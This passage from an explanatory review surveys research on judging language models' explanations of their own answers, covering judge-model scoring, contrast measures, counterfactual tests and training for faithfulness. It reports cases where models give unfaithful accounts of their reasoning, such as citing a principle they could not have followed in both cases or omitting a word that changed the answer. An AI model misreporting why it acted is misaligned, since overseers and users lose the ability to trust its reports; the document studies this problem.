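Explanations scored much higher for supernovae, where the models were usually wrong, than for sepsis, where they were usually right. Across the benchmark, the researchers found no consistent association between explanation scores and accuracy. Asking the models to reason step by step or to question themselves did not reliably raise the scores.

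GPT-5-mini's explanations scored 0.891 on supernovae, although it named the wrong class about four times out of five. The criteria describe what experts look at, such as how fast the light rises and fades, and an explanation can cover all of it and still reach the wrong class. A high score therefore shows that an explanation uses the kind of evidence experts use, but not that the evidence favours its label over another.

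### How far people agree with the judge

Six T-FIX authors checked the judge's work on 35 explanations, with two people checking each one. On a scale that gave half credit for partly correct work, the judge scored 94.3% for splitting explanations into claims, 87.1% for filtering and grouping the claims, and 92.3% for the final matches. The annotators were grading decisions the judge had already made, which may have made them more lenient than if they had first made the decisions themselves.

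Their agreement with each other, corrected for chance, was 0.72 on splitting the explanations but only 0.40 on filtering and grouping and 0.41 on the final matches. People trained for the task also disagreed about which claims mattered, so the judge's errors are not the only source of uncertainty.

Replacing the judge can change the results. Havaldar and colleagues repeated three tasks with two other judge models and concluded that the rankings stayed largely the same. But the rankings changed on one of these tasks, finding safe and unsafe areas in images from gallbladder surgery. GPT-5.2-Pro's explanations ranked last of the six with GPT-5-mini as the judge, second with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and first with Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

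Specialists in each field also reviewed 10 to 20 examples per task and mostly agreed with the judge. In the surgical task, the judge correctly gave no credit to one kind of true but irrelevant claim. For example, "The unsafe region occupies the lower to center-right portion of the image" describes the region's location but gives no surgical reason to consider it unsafe.

The judge did worse when an irrelevant claim sounded like expert reasoning. One explanation claimed that a decline in brightness across all wavelengths "corroborates the classification as a Type Ia supernova". The judge gave this full credit. The claim described the data correctly and mentioned a feature that astronomers use, but the specialists thought it deserved only partial credit because many other short-lived objects in the sky fade in the same way. These interviews produced examples rather than counts, so they don't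 show how often the judge makes this mistake.

### Supporting the label and staying on topic

*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) splits this judgement into separate measurements. Language models were given a claim and two pieces of evidence, decided whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it or was neutral, and explained what made them uncertain. A method called CLUE uses the model's attention to find pairs of phrases that agree or conflict, then prompts the model to use the three most important pairs in its explanation.

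To test whether an explanation fits its label, Sun and colleagues turned the label into a sentence, such as "The claim is refuted by the evidence." They then used an NLI model, DeBERTa-v3, to check whether the explanation entailed that sentence. They measured extraneous content as the share of phrase pairs in the explanation that were not among the three supplied.

Checking only whether explanations support their labels can miss a change in how much extraneous material they mention. On a fact-checking dataset called DRUID, 78% of Qwen2.5-14B's CLUE explanations entailed their label, and 38% of the phrase pairs they mentioned were extraneous. When the researchers also steered the model's attention towards the supplied phrases, the share of extraneous pairs fell to 20%, but the share of explanations that entailed their label hardly changed (77%).

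Both measures have gaps. DeBERTa-v3 is given neither the claim nor the evidence, so an explanation could pass by misreporting the evidence or just restating the label. A phrase pair counts as "extraneous" if it is not on the supplied list, but that list can include fragments of phrases and omit good reasons. Twelve people who compared the explanations ranked the version without attention steering slightly higher for overall quality, although it had more extraneous content. Sun and colleagues suggest that some of the extra points mattered to readers.

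### Subtracting what fits everything

*From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) measures contrast by subtraction in explanations of film recommendations. For each user, an algorithm finds a set of watched films, C, whose removal from the user's history would push the top recommendation out of the top five. A language model receives the genres and release years of films from C and from the rest of the history, and writes a short reason, such as "Because you watched comedy and drama films from 1990s".

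Let m(T, i) be a score from 0 to 1 for how well the explanation T matches film i. The contrast score is

average of m(T, i) over films in C − average of m(T, i) over the other films,

using up to 20 films from each group. A score near zero means that the explanation fits both groups about equally well, and a negative score means that it fits the other films better. The researchers scored the matches with a classifier trained on human judgements.

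| Explanation ("Because you watched …") | Match with C | Contrast | Language quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| "comedy and drama films from 1990s" | 0.53 | 0.08 | 1 |
| "adventure romances from 1995" | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1 |
| "drama films from 1960s to 1990s" | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| "comedy films from 1980s and 1990s" | 0.25 | −0.20 | 1 |

The first explanation reads well, but it is true of about half the films that mattered and about 45% of those that didn't, so it explains very little. The third has by far the best contrast, but its score from the language quality classifier was 0. Across all the systems tested, average language quality ranged from 0.59 to 0.91, while average contrast was at most 0.22.

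Subtraction may also cancel some of a judge's bias. The paper gives five examples with two sets of scores, one from a prompted language model and one from the classifiers trained on human judgements. Their scores for the match with C differed by 0.09 to 0.33, while their contrast scores never differed by more than 0.06. A judge that scores every film too high raises both averages, and subtracting one from the other removes much of the excess. Five examples are too few to establish this, but they are a reason to ask a model judge for comparisons instead of single scores.

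A researcher applying this idea to a sentence pair has to choose what to compare. Comparing how well the explanation fits different pairs would give a high score to the orange vest explanation, as the swap test does. Comparing how strongly the explanation supports each label for the same pair would give it a contrast of about zero, because the vest supports entailment no more than neutral.

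## Is a relevant reason the one the model acted on?

A reason can be relevant to a label even if it didn't influence the model's choice of that label. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the model's reasoning. The input alone can't show whether an explanation is faithful. An explanation can be plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, without being faithful.

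Researchers can't directly read a large model's reasoning, so they usually change the input and see whether the answer changes. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) did this by inserting single words. In one e-SNLI example, the premise describes an older man sweeping the ground while someone with a green bag enters a building, and the hypothesis is that the older man is outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%. After the researchers changed "the building" to "the greyish building", the model gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8% and explained that the man is "sweeping the ground, which implies he is outdoors."

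The only new word in the edited premise was "greyish". Sweeping the ground is a relevant reason, but the man was also sweeping in the original premise, and the model's objection there was that he might be sweeping indoors.

In another pair, a teacher tells her students to be quiet in a museum, and the hypothesis is that she wants them to enjoy a field trip. When the researchers put "exultantly" before "enjoy", the label changed from neutral to contradiction, and this time the explanation mentioned the new word. The table uses both pairs to show the four combinations of relevance and faithfulness, and its last two explanations are invented.

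| Explanation | Relevant to the label | Reports what changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Telling students to be quiet contradicts wanting them to enjoy the trip exultantly. | Yes | Yes |
| The man is sweeping the ground, which implies he is outdoors. | Yes | No |
| The building is greyish. | No | Yes |
| The other person has a green bag. | No | No |

"The building is greyish" gives a reader no reason to think the man is outdoors, but a developer would learn more from it than from the sentence about sweeping, because it reveals a bad decision rule. The same is true when a classifier labels a pair "contradiction" and explains that the hypothesis contains the word "nobody". Training that classifier to give only relevant reasons would hide the rule without removing it.

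Inserting one word can't show everything that influenced an answer. The model may also have relied on the sweeping, even though adding "greyish" changed its answer. The explanation is still unfaithful because it leaves out that word.

### Opposite explanations from one model

An early test looked for contradictions. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, took the best explain-then-predict model from the e-SNLI work and searched for inputs on which it would assert the opposite of its own explanations. The search had four steps:

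1. They trained a second network to work backwards, writing a hypothesis from a premise and an explanation.
2. They turned each of the model's explanations into its opposite, either by deleting "not" or by moving its content into another label's template. "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" became "Eat implies sleep."
3. The backward network wrote a hypothesis to go with the opposite explanation.
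4. They gave the original premise and the new hypothesis to the model, and checked whether it produced the opposite explanation word for word.

One premise describes a man snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis that he is outside in the snow, the model answered "entailment" and explained that snowboarding is done outside. For the hypothesis "The guy is outside", it answered "contradiction" and explained that snowboarding is not done outside.

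The search started from 9,824 test pairs and found 540 distinct pairs of opposite explanations. Camburu and colleagues read 100 of them and judged 82% of the new hypotheses realistic, which leaves about 443 of the 540. The search missed any contradiction that the model worded differently. Changing the template also doesn't always produce a real contradiction. For example, "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" and "Just because someone eats doesn't mean they sleep" are both true, but the method would treat them as opposites because they belong to different labels.

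When a model's explanations contradict each other, either at least one is unfaithful or the model decided badly at least once, but the contradiction alone doesn't show which. Suppose a model says that an image contains a dog when asked one question, and that it contains no dog when asked another. The model may have detected the dog the first time and missed it the second, in which case both explanations are faithful. A model that never contradicts itself may also be giving true statements that play no part in its decisions.

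The snowboarding model predicted its label from the explanation alone, so the false sentence about snowboarding probably produced the label "contradiction". But we can't tell from the sentence why the first network generated it.

### Changing the hypothesis to match the explanation

*Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (Sia, Belyy and colleagues, AAAI 2023) turns the explanation into a prediction about the model. It uses first-order free logic, which, unlike classical logic, allows statements that are neither true nor false. Classical logic therefore has no obvious place for the label "neutral".

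The method treats an explanation as a claim about two things, A and B. It replaces one with the other in the hypothesis and determines which label the model should now give to be consistent with the explanation.

| Original label | Claim in the explanation | Changed hypothesis | Expected label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Protective gear is safety equipment. | A man in protective gear is working on metal. | Entailment |
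| Contradiction | The people are playing woodwind instruments, not the piano. | People are playing woodwind instruments. | Entailment |
| Neutral | Walking down a sidewalk doesn't imply going home from school. | Two kids are walking down a sidewalk. | Entailment |
| Neutral | The same claim | Two kids are going home from school. | Neutral |

The test counts the explanation as unfaithful if the model gives a different label. It needs no trained simulator, so a label cue in the explanation can't help a simulator guess the answer.

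The researchers tested their score on a version of e-SNLI with images as premises, and a language model rewrote the hypotheses. They checked how well the scores separated cases where the classifier agreed with people about the changed hypothesis from cases where it didn't. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation, one version of their score reached 0.63 to 0.75, depending on the label, and LAS reached 0.41 to 0.59. The comparison favours their score because they calculate it in much the same way as the outcome it has to predict. They also left out items where people disagreed with the label that the logic required, and the results were negative with those items included.

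Swapping words can also go wrong. If the hypothesis is that a boy is outside and the explanation is that tire swings are usually outside, a naive swap produces "the boy is a tire swing".

Even with a perfect rewrite, the test wouldn't expose the irrelevant explanation of the hooded men, which is that being in the middle of a street doesn't imply posing for a picture. The first changed hypothesis would be that three people are in the middle of a street, which almost any model would label as entailed. The second would be the original hypothesis, that they are posing for a picture, which the model had already labelled neutral. The explanation would pass, although it leaves out the camera. Passing shows only that the model's answers are consistent with the sentence about the street, not that the sentence led to the label.

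### Predicting the model's other answers

Sia and colleagues tested one or two changed hypotheses per explanation. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested whether a reader can use an explanation to predict the model's answers to a wider range of inputs, which they call counterfactual simulatability. For example, if a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too.

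For each explanation of a yes-or-no answer, language models wrote ten related questions. People then inferred from the explanation how the model would answer each one, or marked the question as one the explanation didn't settle. The main score is

precision = questions where the inferred answer matched the model's / questions where people could infer an answer.

GPT-4 said it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but it said that it isn't. The explanation is relevant and gives correct information, yet it misleads readers about the model.

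Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, and was similar whether the explanation came before or after the answer. It had almost no correlation with people's ratings of how plausible the explanations were (0.012), although different people's ratings correlated with one another at 0.388. Training models to write explanations that people like may therefore do little to make the models more predictable.

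Precision counts only the questions that an explanation settles. A reader can't use "Omnivores can eat meat" to predict whether the model would answer that pigs can use chopsticks, so that question isn't scored. A generic truth can also get high precision without helping the reader. From "A woman is a person", a reader would correctly predict that the model treats women as people in other pairs, but would have predicted that without the explanation.

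Mayne and colleagues avoid this problem with their normalised gain, which measures only what an explanation adds. Each of their 7,000 test cases paired two real records, such as two patients, that differed in at most two features. A model's own explanations helped predictors more than explanations other models wrote for the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This is some of the best evidence that self-explanations carry information about the model as well as the task.

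But for about 6% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. The principle is a relevant reason for the first choice, but the model can't have followed it in both cases.

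Information about the task can also improve predictions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, from June 2026, gave three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters a question about a Wikipedia passage. GPT-5 mini then predicted their answers to another question about the same passage.

| Explanation given to GPT-5 mini | Gain in exactly correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 points |
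| The sentence that most influenced the answer, in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 points |
| The model's own explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 points |

Step-by-step reasoning improved predictions the most, but much of that improvement would have occurred with any model. Llama-3-8B's reasoning improved predictions of that model's answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. About three quarters of the gain therefore seems to come from the information it gives about the passage.

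### Mentioning the word that mattered

The insertions of "greyish" and "exultantly" belong to an experiment on 75 models, with 20,000 inserted words for each of three datasets. An older test counted how often explanations mentioned the words that had changed an answer. A model could get a perfect score on it by repeating the whole input, so Siegel and colleagues measured a correlation instead:

phi-CCT = corr(I, E),

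where I is 1 if the inserted word changed the label and 0 otherwise, and E is 1 if the new explanation mentions the word and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that 10 of 100 inserted words change the label. Short explanations that mention 8 of these 10 words and 9 of the other 90 score 0.56, while longer ones that mention all 10 and 45 of the others score only 0.30. The correlation therefore favours shorter explanations when few insertions change the label, and on one dataset only 1.4% of them changed Qwen2.5-72B's label. To correct for this, the researchers also asked for explanations of different lengths and combined the results into a second score.

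Within each family, larger models did better on this second score, and all the scores rose with task accuracy. Other studies found less consistent results. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the dataset. Mayne and colleagues found steady improvement with size in the Qwen 3 family but no clear trend among proprietary models.

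The insertion test is also crude, since it counts an explanation as reporting the inserted word's influence even if it only mentions "the greyish building" in passing. Siegel and colleagues add that an accurate model has little incentive to hide how it decided on common-sense tasks, so the results may not carry over to cases where people would disapprove of the real reason.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) used the same idea to train two 8-billion-parameter models. In the paper's example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to say whether Jordan did it to be helpful or to take credit. If adding "secretly" changes the answer to taking credit, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy.

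The researchers first trained the models only to predict whether an inserted word had changed their answer. The correlation between predicted and actual influence rose from near zero to over 0.66, but the models still struggled to mention those words when they explained their answers. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, with a reward for mentioning a word if and only if it had changed the answer. This raised phi-CCT from near zero to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on a dataset not used in training. Training on one type of insertion carried over only weakly to another, and for only one of the models.

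The reward doesn't depend on whether the stated reason is relevant. A model gets the same reward for reporting that it relied on "greyish" as for reporting that it relied on "secretly". That is right for finding bad decision rules, but a model trained this way could become more faithful and give worse justifications.

### Asking a model what would change its answer

Researchers can also ask the model to change an input so that its own answer would change. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) calls the result a self-generated counterfactual. It is valid if the model gives the other answer when it sees the changed input afresh, and minimal if no smaller change would have worked.

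Researchers tested seven models on simplified data about incomes, house prices and heart disease. Each dataset contained every combination of values for its two to four features, so the researchers could collect a model's answer to every possible input and find the smallest change to an input that would change the answer.

When the prompt asked only for a changed input, the models nearly always produced valid ones, but the changes were far larger than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 was asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time, with the maximum floors, bathrooms, bedrooms and area. o3 would indeed call this house expensive, but like a generic truth about women and people, the answer reveals almost nothing about where o3's cutoff lies.

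When the prompt asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little. On the income data, average validity fell from 97% to 36%. Across all three datasets, the models found an exact minimum 2.9% of the time without the request and 14.9% with it. Among these seven models, general ability showed no clear relationship with performance, and extra reasoning didn't seem to help, though newer models may do better.

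Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues got better results on text in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (September 2026). They tested ten Llama and Qwen models on film reviews and a two-label version of e-SNLI, and counted an edit as faithful if it changed the model's answer. The share of faithful edits rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. On e-SNLI, it rose from 20% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest, and from 51% to 94% for Qwen.

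These results don't contradict the earlier ones. Nobody can list every possible edit of a sentence, so Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close each edit stayed to the original, not whether a smaller one would have worked. An edit can also change an answer that was wrong to begin with. In a sample exchange from the paper, a model wrongly says that "An animal is running outside" entails that a dog is chasing a ball across a grassy field. Changing "animal" to "cat" makes the model answer "no", so the edit counts as a faithful explanation of a bad decision.

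Under one prompt, the model had to list the words behind its answer and then change only those. This prompt produced the edits that best matched the evidence people had highlighted in 15 of 20 comparisons. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that it also made the explanations less faithful, but their figures support this only for some models. Its edits changed the model's answer more often than the plain prompt's edits did in 11 of the 20 comparisons, and less often in 9.

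The losses include those of the three largest Qwen models on both tasks. For the largest, on film reviews, the share of edits that changed the answer fell from 94% to 83%, while the share of changes located within human-highlighted evidence rose from 54% to 60%. At least for these models, the prompt made the explanations look more like human ones but describe the model less well.

### What a good account of a decision earns

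Wang argues in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (May 2026) that predicting a decision, giving a plausible rationale for it and explaining it are separate achievements that need separate evidence. The paper is about language models that explain people's choices, so it applies only by analogy to models that explain their own labels.

Wang's main example is a model that predicts how people will gamble and writes that they are averse to losses. A system that only attached a textbook term to each predicted choice could write the same thing. To justify the explanation, researchers would have to say exactly what it is meant to capture, rule out such a system, and run a test suited to the claim, such as presenting the same gamble as a gain instead of a loss. They would also have to limit the claim to the setting they tested.

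A classifier can likewise choose "contradiction" because of the word "nobody" and then write a sound explanation about race tracks and yards. Someone judging only the explanation's relevance would accept it. Evidence of what the model acted on is easier to get than it would be for a person, though, because researchers can rerun the model on a changed input with no memory of the first one.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, in *From Plausible to Actionable* (July 2026), are less sure that such reruns settle the question. They note that a language model's answer can vary between runs or change because of a missing comma. It can also stay the same after researchers remove the words that an explanation cites, because the model uses general knowledge instead. On this view, "greyish" may have merely tipped an unstable answer rather than served as a decision rule. Repeating the test with other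 colours and buildings would help distinguish these possibilities.

They propose judging a self-explanation by whether it helps people make decisions and act on them. For instance, a model could lay out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. The doctor would then assess the explanation as an argument, and its value wouldn't depend on showing how the model reached its conclusion.

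Herrewijnen and colleagues also write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and that usefulness doesn't replace faithfulness, so their position is closer to Wang's than it first sounds. These claims conflict with the rest of their argument unless the need for faithfulness depends on the action. For example, a doctor can check the evidence for a diagnosis against the patient's records, regardless of why the model cited it. But the doctor may not check, because people often find these explanations persuasive even when the model is wrong.

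A patient may instead hear that the model would have predicted a low risk of heart disease if their blood pressure had been 110 rather than 135. This is a claim about the model, so it can't be confirmed from the records. Someone has to run the model again with the lower figure.
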